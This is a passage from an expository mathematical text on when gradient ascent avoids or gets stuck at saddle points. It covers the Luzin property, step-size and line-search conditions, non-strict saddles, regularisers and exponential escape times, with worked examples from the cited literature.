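It remains to show that each of these sets has measure zero. Each Wᵢ does, and pulling it back through g preserves this as long as g never maps a set of positive measure into a set of measure zero. Musat and Boumal identify this condition, the Luzin N⁻¹ property, as the link between the local and global parts of the proof.

They also use a 1987 theorem of Ponomarev that makes the condition easier to check. A continuously differentiable map g has the property exactly when its Jacobian is invertible at almost every point. Where the Jacobian is invertible, the inverse function theorem gives g a smooth local inverse, which sends sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero. The remaining points have measure zero by assumption, so they cannot give a preimage positive measure. Conversely, Sard's theorem shows that g sends the points with a singular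 Jacobian into a set of measure zero, so g would violate the property if those points had positive measure.

The condition holds when η < 1/β, where β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Every curvature λ then lies between −β and β, so every factor 1 + ηλ is positive and the Jacobian is invertible everywhere. The map g also sends distinct points to distinct points, because if g(θ) = g(φ), then |θ − φ| = η|∇J(θ) − ∇J(φ)| ≤ ηβ|θ − φ|, which is possible only if θ = φ.

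Gradient flow needs no such restriction on η because it doesn't take discrete steps. Running the flow backwards undoes it, so the map that carries each point one unit of time along the flow has a smooth inverse. Musat and Boumal remark that the theorem therefore covers any flow that exists for all times.

### How one step can feed a saddle

A factor 1 + ηλ is zero where the curvature λ is −1/η. At such a point, one step of gradient ascent goes to the top of the local parabola. If the curvature is −1/η throughout a region, one step can map the whole region onto a lower-dimensional set, which may be the stable set of a saddle.

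Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, construct an example. With the sign reversed, it is

J(x, y) = q(y)x² − y²/4,

where q is 1 for y ≤ 10 and −1 for y ≥ 30, with a smooth transition between. The only critical point is the origin, a strict saddle with curvatures 2 and −1/2. For y ≥ 30 the curvature along x is −2, and with η = 1/2 the factor is 1 − 2/2 = 0. One step sends (x, y) to (0, 3y/4). The iterates then stay on the line x = 0 and slide along it into the saddle. From (1, 40) they come within 0.01 of it after 29 steps. Every other start with y ≥ 30 ends there as well, so a random start reaches the saddle with positive probability.

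The failure disappears if η changes slightly. With η = 0.49, each step multiplies x by 0.02 when y ≥ 30. A run from (1, 40) shrinks x to about 0.0002, but not to zero. Once y is below 10, x nearly doubles at each step, and it passes 1 at the sixteenth step.

Musat and Boumal give a more extreme case. Their function equals (y² − x²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and −(x² + y²)/2 beyond distance 2, with a smooth transition between them. With η = 1, the method reaches the saddle in one step from every starting point beyond distance 2. Near the saddle the factors are 0 and 2, so the local part of the argument still holds and only the pull-back fails.

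### Weaker conditions on the step size

Successive papers weakened the hypotheses.

| Result | Step size | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2016 | η < 1/β | gradient β-Lipschitz everywhere, countably many saddles |
| Panageas and Piliouras | η < 1/β | gradient β-Lipschitz on an open convex region that ascent never leaves |
| Schaeffer and McCalla | η < 2/β | a similar region, in which the points with a curvature of exactly −1/η have measure zero and include no saddle |
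| Musat and Boumal | almost every η > 0 | J twice continuously differentiable |

Restricting the analysis to a region matters because few objectives have a Lipschitz gradient on the whole space. Panageas and Piliouras point out that even cubic polynomials do not. In the two-peak landscape, the curvature is unbounded, but its absolute value is at most 11 on the region |x| < 2, |y| < 1. Ascent with η = 1/12 never leaves this region, so the theorem applies there.

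The natural limit on the step size η is 2/β because gradient ascent on a concave quadratic converges from every start only if η < 2/β. For steps between 1/β and 2/β, Schaeffer and McCalla assume that the Jacobian is singular only on a set of measure zero, and their example shows that this assumption is necessary. They also show that positive curvature never makes the Jacobian singular, because it only pushes its eigenvalues above 1. If no curvature of J lies below −β₋, any η < 1/β₋ keeps the Jacobian invertible, however large the positive curvatures are. The argument also covers schedules that lower the step size finitely many times at preset iterations.

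Musat and Boumal removed the Lipschitz assumption by varying η instead of θ. For a fixed θ, the determinant of the Jacobian I + ηH(θ) is a polynomial in η of degree at most n. It equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for at most n values of η. The set of pairs (θ, η) with a singular Jacobian therefore contains finitely many points for each θ. By Fubini's theorem, this set has measure zero, and for almost every η the set of θ with a singular Jacobian also has measure zero. Ponomarev's theorem then gives the Luzin property. A stronger version of the centre-stable manifold theorem, which Hirsch and colleagues published in 1977, also removes the requirement that the Jacobian be invertible at the saddle.

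The result holds for almost every step size but not for all of them, because it fails at η = 1 for the function that sends distant starting points straight to the saddle. For some objectives, the Luzin property holds without any adjustment of η. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) verifies it for linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence. The proof uses the fact that the determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and the zeros of a nonzero polynomial have measure zero. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the property to networks with piecewise analytic activation functions, for almost every step size.

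Gradient ascent with large steps can avoid saddles and still fail to reach a maximum. Near a maximum, each step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature λ by about 1 + ηλ. If η > 2/|λ|, this factor is below −1 and the maximum is unstable. Panageas and Piliouras use this to show that if the sharpest curvature at every maximum exceeds γ in absolute value, ascent can reach maxima from almost every start only if η < 2/γ. At the peaks of the two-peak landscape, the sharpest curvature is −2, and with η = 1.1 typical runs near the right-hand peak alternate between x ≈ 0.81 and x ≈ 1.12 without settling. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) cites a corresponding theorem by Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar that, for linear networks above a critical step size, the starts that converge to a minimiser of the loss have measure zero.

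### Choosing the step by line search

Many implementations choose a new η at each step. The standard Armijo backtracking search tries η₀, τη₀, τ²η₀ and so on, and accepts the first value of η that raises J by at least rη|∇J(θ)|², where τ and r are constants between 0 and 1. The theorems for a fixed map do not apply, because a tiny change in θ can change the accepted η, which makes the update discontinuous. Lee and colleagues warned in 2016 that greedy methods with a precise line search may still get stuck.

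Musat and Boumal change the search so that it starts from the last accepted step size, instead of η₀, whenever the gradient norm is below a chosen threshold. If the iterates converge to a saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below the threshold, and from then on the step size never increases. Near the saddle, the gradient has some local Lipschitz constant β, and every step size up to 2(1 − r)/β passes the test. Only finitely many of the values η₀, τη₀, τ²η₀, … exceed this bound, so the step size eventually stops changing, and the theorem for a fixed step size applies to the rest of the run.

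The step sizes used in the earlier steps are unknown, but each was one of countably many candidates. For almost every η₀, all the candidate maps have the Luzin property, so pulling a set of measure zero back through all of them gives a countable union of sets of measure zero. The method then avoids strict saddles from almost every start. The result allows steps far above 2/β, but it does not cover the unmodified search, whose step sizes do not seem to settle.

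### Momentum, mirror and proximal methods

The same argument works for any smooth update rule if strict saddles are unstable fixed points of the rule and the rule has the Luzin property. In their 2017 paper, Lee and colleagues check this for several methods:

- The proximal point method moves from θ to the φ that maximises J(φ) − |φ − θ|²/(2η). At a critical point its factors are 1/(1 − ηλ), which exceed 1 when λ is positive and η < 1/β.
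- Coordinate ascent updates one parameter at a time. Its step limit depends on the largest second derivative along a single coordinate, which can be much smaller than β. For J = −(θ₁ + … + θₙ)²/2, β is n, but the second derivative along each coordinate has size 1, so the permitted steps are n times as long.
- Mirror ascent takes its steps in transformed coordinates. On probability vectors one version is the multiplicative-weights rule, which multiplies each xᵢ by exp(η ∂J/∂xᵢ) and rescales the vector so that its entries sum to 1.

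If coordinate ascent picks its coordinates at random, the map changes from step to step. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) handles this with a random version of the centre-stable manifold theorem, in which the surface W depends on the sequence of coordinates chosen.

Methods with momentum remember a velocity as well as a position, so the argument takes place in a space of 2n dimensions. Castera (2021), in *Inertial Newton Algorithms Avoiding Strict Saddle Points*, studies a flow that combines momentum with curvature information. Restated for ascent, it is

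θ″ + aθ′ − bH(θ)θ′ = ∇J(θ), with a, b > 0.

Setting b = 0 gives the heavy-ball flow, in which θ moves like a ball with friction. Near a critical point, a displacement along a direction of curvature λ evolves like e^(Xt), where X² + (a − bλ)X − λ = 0. The product of the two roots is −λ, so if λ is positive, the roots have opposite signs and the positive root makes the displacement grow. Strict saddles are therefore unstable for every choice of a and b. The momentum flow avoids strict saddles even though it behaves partly like Newton's method, which with full steps is attracted to critical points of every type. Castera proves a matching result for a discrete algorithm with small enough fixed steps, provided the critical points are isolated and the gradient is Lipschitz.

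### Why J must be twice differentiable

The proof linearises g at the saddle, which requires a Hessian there. Without one, a direction in which J rises quadratically does not guarantee escape. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, demonstrate this with an example that for ascent becomes

J(x, y) = 2x² − (|x| + |y|)² = x² − 2|x||y| − y².

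J increases as x² along the x-axis, so the origin is not a maximum. But the y-axis is a sharp ridge, and the flow from nearby points reaches it and then follows it to the origin. In the quadrant where x and y are positive, the flow is dx/dt = 2x − 2y, dy/dt = −2x − 2y. Solving this linear system shows that every starting point with y > (1 + √2)x reaches the ridge. By symmetry, the starting points that flow to the origin fill two 45-degree wedges around the y-axis, which together cover a quarter of the plane.

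Rounding off the kinks does not help if the function still lacks a continuous second derivative. Davis and Drusvyatskiy smooth the example into its Moreau envelope, which has a continuous gradient, but gradient steps from a whole wedge of starting points still converge to the origin. However, almost every small linear tilt of the function removes this behaviour.

They also find a class of kinks that causes no trouble. The function J(x, y) = y² − |x| has a kink across the line x = 0 but rises quadratically along it, and only starting points on the x-axis lead to the origin. An active strict saddle is a critical point on a smooth surface where J is sharp across the surface and rises quadratically along it. Near such a point, the proximal update is smooth even though J is not. Averaging each update with the current point also gives the Luzin property, and the proximal point method then avoids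 active strict saddles from almost every starting point.

### Almost every bounded run on a Morse function reaches a maximum

Let J be a Morse function whose gradient is β-Lipschitz, and let 0 < η < 1/β. Saddle avoidance and the results on Morse functions together imply that, for almost every starting point, gradient ascent with step size η either produces an unbounded sequence or converges to a local maximum of J.

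The Morse property ensures that bounded iterates converge to a single critical point, and that this point is either a strict local maximum or a strict saddle. The set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has measure zero, so almost every starting point with bounded iterates leads to a strict local maximum.

If the iterates did not converge to a single point, they could keep returning close to a saddle without converging to it, as Musat and Boumal note, and the avoidance theorem would not rule this out. Without nondegeneracy, the limit could be a non-strict saddle, which the theorem also does not cover.

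If J tends to −∞ in every direction, every run is bounded and almost every starting point leads to a local maximum. Lee and colleagues had already combined these two results in 2016, assuming isolated critical points and bounded level sets. According to Musat and Boumal, Goudou and Munier used the stable manifold theorem in 2007 to argue that a heavy-ball-type flow on such a Morse function generically reaches a local optimum. Castera proves the same for the flow that adds curvature information.

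The modified line search does not require knowing β. Musat and Boumal prove that, for functions that satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality at every critical point, its iterates either diverge to infinity or converge to a point. For almost every η₀ and almost every starting point, if the iterates converge, the function has no positive curvature at the limit. Morse functions satisfy the inequality with exponent 1/2, and their critical points without positive curvature are local maxima.

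The maximum that ascent reaches need not be global. Adding x/10 to the two-peak landscape raises the right peak to about 0.10, lowers the left peak to about −0.10, and moves the saddle to x ≈ −0.10. With η = 1/12 and a start drawn uniformly from |x| < 2, |y| < 1, ascent still reaches a peak with probability one, but about 47% of runs end at the lower peak. With small enough steps, every nondegenerate maximum has an open basin, so a start drawn from a distribution with positive density everywhere has a positive chance of ending at any of them, however low.

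The theorem also does not bound the time needed to escape a saddle, because it excludes only a set of measure zero and allows starting points arbitrarily close to that set. In the two-peak landscape with η = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the initial distance from the line x = 0 adds about 24 steps before the iterates leave the neighbourhood of the saddle.

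## Why nondegenerate maxima alone are not enough

The theorem that almost every bounded run reaches a local maximum assumes that every critical point of J is nondegenerate. Nondegeneracy at the maxima alone is enough for geometric convergence near a maximum, but not for this theorem, because it allows non-strict saddles, and a non-strict saddle can attract a set of starting points with positive volume.

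### A saddle that attracts half the plane

Consider

J(x, y) = x³/3 − x⁴/4 − y²/2.

The gradient of J is (x²(1 − x), −y), which vanishes only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2x − 3x² and −1. At (1, 0) both curvatures are −1, so it is a nondegenerate maximum, with J = 1/12. It is the only local maximum and also the global one. At the origin the curvatures are 0 and −1. Near there, J behaves like x³/3 along the x-axis, rising to the right and falling to the left, so the origin is a saddle. The saddle is non-strict because neither curvature is positive.

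Under gradient flow, dy/dt = −y and dx/dt = x²(1 − x). Since dx/dt is positive for every negative x and zero at x = 0, a trajectory that starts with x < 0 moves right, cannot pass 0, and converges to the saddle. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from |x| < 2, |y| < 1, the trajectory converges to the saddle with probability one half.

The trajectory approaches 0 slowly. With u = −x, the equation becomes d(1/u)/dt = 1 + u, so 1/u eventually grows at a rate close to 1 and u shrinks like 1/t. Starting from x = −1, the trajectory reaches x ≈ −0.0095 at t = 100 and x ≈ −0.0001 at t = 10,000. The gradient shrinks like 1/t², so a convergence test based on a small gradient is soon satisfied.

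Gradient ascent with small steps behaves the same way. The update x + ηx²(1 − x) leaves 0 fixed and increases with x where 1 + η(2x − 3x²) is positive, so it sends negative values there to negative values. The modified line search does not help either. Musat and Boumal show that, on the x³ example, it accepts any initial step size up to 1/3 from an interval of starting points, so it reduces to the fixed-step method and converges to the saddle.

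On small enough regions, this J violates the theorem's assumptions only by having zero curvature at the saddle. It is a polynomial, it tends to −∞ in all directions, and its two critical points are isolated. Conversely, all the maxima of −(ab − 1)²/2 are degenerate, but its only saddle is strict, so the flow reaches a maximum from almost every start. The curvatures at the saddles affect whether a run reaches a maximum, and those at the maxima affect how fast it finishes. Runs that get past a non-strict saddle can still slow down near it, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) links such saddles to plateaus in training.

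### Tilting the landscape

Almost every linear tilt turns J into a Morse function. Adding ax to J changes the flow along x to dx/dt = a + x² − x³, and whether a small tilt removes the problem depends on the sign of a.

If a is positive, the saddle disappears. The only critical point left is the maximum near x = 1, and every trajectory reaches it. Near x = 0 the speed is about a + x², so x is about √a · tan(√a · t). The tangent runs from −∞ to ∞ while its argument increases by π, so passing the former saddle takes about π/√a units of time, or about 31 for a = 0.01. The slow crossing of the tilted −x³ has the same cause.

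In dynamical systems this is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and vanish as a parameter changes. According to *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008), the inverse-square-root delay holds for every generic bifurcation of this type in a smooth system, in any number of dimensions. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) uses the term "ghost" for the slow region that remains after the equilibria vanish. In our example the ghost is at the origin, where the size of the gradient has a local minimum equal to a.

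If a is negative, the saddle splits into a maximum and a strict saddle. For a = −0.01, the new maximum is at x ≈ −0.096, with curvatures of about −0.22 and −1, and the strict saddle is at x ≈ 0.106, with curvatures of about 0.18 and −1. The original maximum moves to x ≈ 0.990. All three points are nondegenerate, so the tilted function is a Morse function, and almost every trajectory reaches a local maximum. But every start with x < 0.106, including those that used to lead to the saddle, now leads to the left maximum, where the tilted objective is about 0.0006, compared with 0.073 at the right one.

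For a = −b with b small, the poor maximum has a curvature of about −2√b along x, and the barrier between it and the strict saddle has height 4b^(3/2)/3, or about 10⁻⁹ when b = 10⁻⁶. A Morse function can therefore be almost indistinguishable from one with a non-strict saddle, although the μ-Morse condition rules out tilts with 2√b well below μ.

### Saddles with one flat direction

Zero curvature does not always create a trap. Suppose a saddle has one zero curvature and all the others are negative. Nearby trajectories quickly approach a curve, called a centre manifold, that is tangent to the flat direction, and then move slowly along it. Let s be the position on this curve, with the saddle at s = 0, and suppose J changes along it like c·s^m.

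If m is odd, J rises on one side of the saddle and falls on the other. Trajectories on the lower side climb to the saddle, so it attracts a set of starting points with positive measure. If m is even and c is positive, J rises on both sides, and only a set of starting points with measure zero leads to the saddle.

*Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) gives an example with m = 4, which with the sign reversed is J(x, y) = −x²y − y². At the origin the curvatures are 0 and −2, and J does not increase along any straight line near the origin. Along the parabola y = −x²/2, however, J equals x⁴/4. Near this curve the flow satisfies dx/dt ≈ x³, so x moves away from 0 on both sides, and the only starting points near the origin that lead to the saddle are those on the y-axis.

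### Blowing up the saddle

When a saddle has several flat directions, trajectories can approach it in more complicated ways. Achour and colleagues analyse some of these cases by blowing up the saddle, which means replacing the point with the sphere of all directions leading out of it.

Let P be the first nonzero term in the Taylor expansion of J − J(θ*) at the saddle θ*, and let k ≥ 2 be its degree. Write a displacement as v = ru, where r is its length and u its direction, and let p be the restriction of P to unit vectors. To leading order, J − J(θ*) is r^k p(u), and the flow is

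dr/dt = k r^(k−1) p(u), du/dt = r^(k−2) ∇p(u).

For k ≥ 3 both speeds vanish as r tends to 0, which is why linearising at the saddle gives no information. Dividing both by r^(k−2) changes the speed along each path but not the path itself, and gives

dr/dτ = k r p(u), du/dτ = ∇p(u).

These equations also make sense at r = 0, where they describe gradient ascent of p on the sphere. The rest points are the critical points u* of p. Near one of them, r grows or shrinks at the rate k p(u*), and small deviations in direction grow or shrink at rates given by the curvatures of p. The rest point is unstable if p(u*) is positive, because the trajectory moves outward, or if p has a positive curvature at u*, because the trajectory turns away from u*.

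A saddle is *weakly strict* if p has a direction of positive curvature at every critical point u* with p(u*) ≤ 0. All the rest points are then unstable, and by the centre-stable manifold theorem, the trajectories that stay near any one of them lie in a set of measure zero. A weakly strict saddle is *tamed* if the critical points of p are isolated. There are then finitely many of them, since the sphere is compact, and the direction of any trajectory that stays close enough to the saddle eventually remains near one of them. The pull-back argument used for strict saddles then covers all earlier starting points.

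Two cubic functions show the difference that the condition makes. Both have a zero Hessian at the origin.

- For J = x³ + y³, the two coordinates evolve separately, and every start with x < 0 and y < 0 flows to the origin. In this case p has a local maximum at the angle 225°, where its value is about −0.71, so the saddle is not weakly strict.
- For J = x³ − 3xy², known as the monkey saddle, p is cos 3φ at angle φ. Its only critical points with p ≤ 0 are minima, where the curvature is positive, so the saddle is weakly strict and tamed. Only three rays lead to it, at 60°, 180° and 300°.

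The saddle of x³/3 − x⁴/4 − y²/2 fails the condition, as it must, because the flow does not avoid it. There P = −y²/2, and p reaches its maximum, zero, in the two directions along the x-axis. The maximum of p is also zero at any other non-strict saddle with a negative Hessian eigenvalue, so a non-strict saddle can be weakly strict only if its Hessian is zero. The condition is sufficient for avoidance but not necessary, since the flow also avoids the saddle of −x²y − y², which fails it.

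Achour and colleagues prove two main results. If every point of a set C is a tamed weakly strict saddle of a smooth function J, the set of starting points from which the flow converges to a point of C has measure zero. If J is also analytic and not constant, and C is a compact connected component of its critical points, then even the set of starting points from which the flow comes arbitrarily close to C has measure zero. Neither theorem covers gradient ascent with finite steps.

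Their example (xyz − 1)²/2 becomes J = −(xyz − 1)²/2 for ascent. At the origin P = xyz, which has fourteen critical points on the unit sphere. Four have p > 0 and four are minima with p < 0. The other six lie on the coordinate axes, where p = 0 and the curvatures are +1 and −1. The origin is therefore a tamed weakly strict saddle. We can also find its stable set directly, because the flow keeps x² − y² and y² − z² constant. A trajectory that converges to the origin must have x² = y² = z² throughout, so it lies on one of four lines through the origin. It approaches the origin only on the half of each line where xyz < 0. The motion on these half-lines resembles that of the cubic trap, but the four half-lines together have zero volume.

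### Deep linear networks

The function −(xyz − 1)²/2 is the objective of the smallest linear network with two hidden layers, which has one unit in each. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) classifies the critical points of linear networks of any size under the squared loss and mild assumptions on the data. Every saddle is strict in networks with one hidden layer, but networks with two or more have large sets of both strict and non-strict saddles. The number of possible loss values at non-strict saddles equals the width of the narrowest layer, and each such saddle gives the best fit achievable by a matrix of some limited rank. For sufficiently wide networks with Xavier initialisation, a standard random scheme, the paper reinterprets an earlier convergence proof to show that gradient descent does not encounter non-strict saddles.

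For general initialisations, the blow-up paper proposes a simple test that compares the number of weight matrices that are zero at the saddle with the degree of the first nonzero term in the expansion of the loss there. Achour and colleagues state that the saddle is weakly strict if the two numbers are equal. This would include the saddle at the all-zero network whenever the inputs and targets are correlated. However, the proof relies on a lemma that requires the second derivatives of p not to vanish at the critical direction, and they can vanish when there are four or more layers. For J = −(abcd − 1)²/2, the first term is P = abcd. In the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), p and all its second derivatives are zero, so the origin does not meet the definition.

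With a continuous random initialisation, the flow still avoids the all-zero network with probability one. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the difference W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ stays constant along the flow. A trajectory can therefore converge to zero only if all these differences are zero at the start, which has probability zero. This argument does not cover non-strict saddles at which some of the weight matrices are nonzero.

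Tameness is also rare in networks. For abcd, every direction with two zero coordinates is critical, so the critical directions fill whole circles. In wider networks, rotating the units of a hidden layer leaves P unchanged, so critical directions usually come in continuous families. Achour and colleagues conjecture that their theorem holds for analytic functions without tameness, and they say a proof would allow many applications to linear networks.

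### Searching for higher-order ascent directions

An algorithm can also use higher derivatives to look for an ascent direction. Anandkumar and Ge call a point a p-th order local optimum if J rises near it by at most a constant times the distance to the power p + 1. For p = 3, with a Lipschitz third derivative, this is equivalent to three conditions: the gradient is zero, no curvature is positive, and the third derivative is zero along every direction of zero curvature. An algorithm can check these conditions in polynomial time by finding the null space of the Hessian and testing whether the third derivative vanishes on it. At the cubic trap, the null space is the x-axis and the third derivative along it is 2, so the test detects the saddle.

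A method that checks only exactly flat directions would still fail near the saddle. At x = −0.1 the curvature along x is −0.23, so no direction is flat. Anandkumar and Ge therefore use a "competitive subspace", in which the curvature is small relative to the third derivative. Their algorithm alternates a second-order step with a third-order step along a random direction in this subspace, choosing the sign that increases J. If the set of points where J is at least its starting value is bounded, every limit point satisfies the third-order conditions. The algorithm can also leave a true maximum whose curvature is small enough compared with the third derivative, so it would escape the shallow maximum that a tiny negative tilt creates. The main drawback is that the third derivative has n³ entries, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters.

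The approach does not extend to fourth order. Anandkumar and Ge prove that finding a fourth-order local optimum is NP-hard, even for smooth functions with bounded derivatives whose optimum lies in the unit ball. The proof reduces from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a homogeneous polynomial of degree four ever takes a positive value. Subtracting |θ|⁶ from such a polynomial gives a well-behaved objective. If the polynomial is never positive, the origin is the only fourth-order optimum, and otherwise every fourth-order optimum has a positive value. Finding a fourth-order optimum therefore decides whether the polynomial is ever positive. This worst-case result applies to algorithms that must work on every such function and does not imply that gradient flow gets trapped. For example, the third-order test does not detect the saddle of −x²y − y², but the flow still avoids it.

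### Quadratic and linear regularisers

Another option is to regularise the objective, but the most common regulariser, a quadratic penalty, can make a non-strict saddle worse. In the cubic example, subtracting αx²/2 with a small α > 0 leaves the origin critical, because the penalty has zero gradient there, but changes its curvature along x to −α. The saddle becomes a nondegenerate maximum that attracts every start to the left of x ≈ α. Adding αx²/2 instead makes the origin a strict saddle, but creates a new maximum at x ≈ −α that attracts every start with x < 0. With either sign, gradient ascent still gets stuck from some starts. Ubl, Hale and Yazdani (2023) reject quadratic penalties for this reason in *Linear Regularizers Enforce the Strict Saddle Property*.

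Weight decay, which penalises the squares of a network's weights, has the same effect on linear networks. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) prove in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that with two or more hidden layers and a scalar output, any positive weight decay makes the all-zero network a local optimum with a nondegenerate Hessian. With one hidden layer, it is a saddle unless the penalty is strong enough to make it the global optimum. In the scalar case with one hidden layer, a penalty γ(a² + b²)/2 changes the curvatures of −(ab − 1)²/2 at the origin from ±1 to 1 − γ and −1 − γ, so the saddle stays strict while γ < 1. With two hidden layers, the function −(abc − 1)²/2 has no curvature at the origin, so the penalty makes all three curvatures −γ. This turns a saddle that the flow avoids from almost every start into a maximum with a basin of positive volume, which extends to about a =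 b = c = γ along the diagonal. Ziyin and colleagues add that common initialisation schemes can start a deep network inside this basin when inputs and targets are only weakly correlated.

Adding a linear term to the objective makes the gradient at the saddle nonzero, which can push the iterates through if the term has the right sign. A small random tilt of the cubic example has the wrong sign half the time. A single tilt for the whole space can also fail with either sign. Ubl and colleagues give an example that, rewritten for ascent, is J(x) = (1 − x²)³. It has a maximum at 0 and non-strict saddles at −1 and 1. The saddle at −1 attracts iterates that start to its left, and the saddle at 1 attracts those that start to its right. A positive tilt lets iterates pass −1 but creates a poor maximum near 1, and a negative tilt does the reverse.

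Their method therefore chooses the tilt locally. When the gradient norm falls below a threshold ε, the algorithm records the current gradient g, adds a small random perturbation to the iterate, and follows ∇J + g until the norm of ∇J rises above ε again. In the cubic example with ε = 0.01, a trajectory coming from the left enters the region at x ≈ −0.1, by which time y is usually negligible. The recorded gradient points right and acts as a positive tilt of about 0.01, so the trajectory leaves at x ≈ 0.1 after about π/(2√ε) ≈ 16 units of time.

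Ubl and colleagues prove that the method almost always leaves the neighbourhood of a saddle in finite time, under two assumptions. Each region of small gradient must contain only one connected set of critical points, and the chosen tilt must not create a new maximum or degenerate critical point near a saddle. The second assumption holds for many non-strict saddles but is hard to check in advance for a general objective.

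The tilt also shifts the point where the method settles near a maximum. If all curvatures near the maximum are at most −α, the loss in J is at most ε²/(2α). Ubl and colleagues tested this on the two-dimensional version of (1 − x²)³, which has a peak of height 1 at the origin surrounded by a ring of non-strict saddles of height 0. From (1, 1), ordinary gradient descent on the negated function stopped at the ring after 10,979 steps. With ε = 0.7, the regularised method passed the ring and stopped close to the peak. With smaller thresholds, the method had a smaller final error but took longer to pass the ring. Thresholds near the largest permitted value, about 1.717, slowed the final convergence.

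## How long it takes to leave a saddle

The theorem that gradient ascent avoids strict saddles from almost every start gives no time bound. Near the saddle, however, the time is easy to compute. Let γ > 0 be the curvature of J along the escape direction, and let u₀ be the size of the starting offset from the saddle along that direction. Each step multiplies the offset by about 1 + ηγ, so it reaches an exit radius r after about

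t = ln(r/u₀) / ln(1 + ηγ)

steps. At the saddle of the two-peak landscape γ = 1. With η = 0.1 and r = 0.1, escape takes about 121 steps from an offset of 10⁻⁶ and 266 steps from 10⁻¹². An offset a million times smaller costs little more than twice as many steps.

The escape time depends more strongly on the curvature γ than on the offset u₀. For small ηγ it is roughly ln(r/u₀)/(ηγ), so halving the curvature doubles the time. With γ = 10⁻⁴ and the same η and r, escape from an offset of 10⁻⁶ takes more than a million steps. At every critical point of a μ-Morse function, any positive curvature is at least μ, so the time at each saddle is at most about ln(r/u₀)/(ημ).

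A random start rarely has a tiny offset. If the offset is uniform between −r and r, the probability that escape takes more than t steps is (1 + ηγ)^(−t). With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, escape takes about ten steps on average, and about one run in 14,000 needs more than a hundred. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) describe two ways to make escape from a single saddle extremely slow, both of which they consider unnatural. The first is to draw the start from an exponentially thin band around the stable set. The second is to start exponentially far away, on a long slope where the offset halves at every step on the way to the saddle.

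A run that passes a saddle usually approaches it before leaving. If J is quadratic, the squared distance to the saddle after t steps is a sum of terms vᵢ²(1 + ηλᵢ)^(2t). Each term is convex in t, so once the distance starts to grow it keeps growing. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2021), in *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, prove the same pattern near strict saddles of more general functions. They also show that a run crosses a ball of radius ε around the saddle in O(log(1/ε)) steps if its component along the escape directions is large enough when it enters. Their algorithm checks this condition and takes a single second-order step if the condition does not hold.

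### Chains of saddles

A saddle can shrink the offset that a run needs to escape the next one. Suppose J has curvature γ along x₁ and −Γ along x₂ at the first saddle, so that each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + ηγ and x₂ by 1 − ηΓ. Suppose the path then leads to a second saddle, where x₂ is the escape direction and has curvature γ. After t₁ steps at the first saddle, x₂ has shrunk by a factor (1 − ηΓ)^t₁, and growing back takes at least (Γ/γ)t₁ steps. Including this regrowth, the time to leave the second saddle is at least (1 + Γ/γ)t₁. If a third coordinate shrinks during both stays and is the escape direction at a third saddle, leaving that saddle takes at least (1 + Γ/γ)²t₁ steps.

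Du and colleagues turn this into a function of d variables. A run that starts in the cube [−1, 1]^d passes d saddles in turn. At the k-th saddle, the curvature is 2 along x_k, the only escape direction, and −2e ≈ −5.4 along every other coordinate. Polynomial pieces join the neighbourhoods of the saddles into a tube that ends at a local maximum. Reflecting the tube in every coordinate gives 2^d maxima, one for each combination of signs, and Whitney's extension theorem extends the function to the rest of the space. The bounds on J and on the Lipschitz constants of its gradient and Hessian grow at most polynomially with d.

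If gradient ascent starts at a uniformly random point in the cube and its step size is at most 1/β, where β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, then with probability one it stays at least a constant distance from every local maximum for e^(Ω(d)) steps. A similar result holds with high probability for normally distributed starts.

With the step size 1/(4e) ≈ 0.092, each step multiplies the escaping coordinate by 1.18 and halves the coordinates that have yet to escape. If every coordinate starts at 0.5 and we ignore the transitions between saddles, the escape times are:

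| Saddle | Offset along the escape direction on arrival | Steps to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 51 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 261 |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | 1,334 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴⁹⁹ | 6,811 |

In exact arithmetic the tenth saddle would take about 24 million steps. In standard double precision the run would never leave the fifth saddle, because the offset there is smaller than the smallest positive number the format can represent, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and rounds to zero.

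*A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of two variables on which the time grows exponentially with the number of saddles, so this kind of failure does not require high dimension. The saddles are arranged like a staircase, and the two coordinates take turns as the escape direction. In simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually got stuck at one of them because of rounding error, while a version with random noise reached the optimum. The function has a Lipschitz gradient but lacks second derivatives in places, so it is less smooth than the one by Du and colleagues.

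The delay can occur even when the saddles are nondegenerate. In the construction by Du and colleagues, every curvature at the saddles along the path has absolute value at least 2. The construction relies on maxima outside the region that contains the starting points. Du and colleagues leave open whether the exponential delay can also occur with a maximum inside that region, although they expect a similar construction to work. They also note that gradient descent can do well on problems with special structure. For example, earlier work by Jain and colleagues shows that, from a reasonable random start, it stays away from all saddles in the matrix square-root problem.

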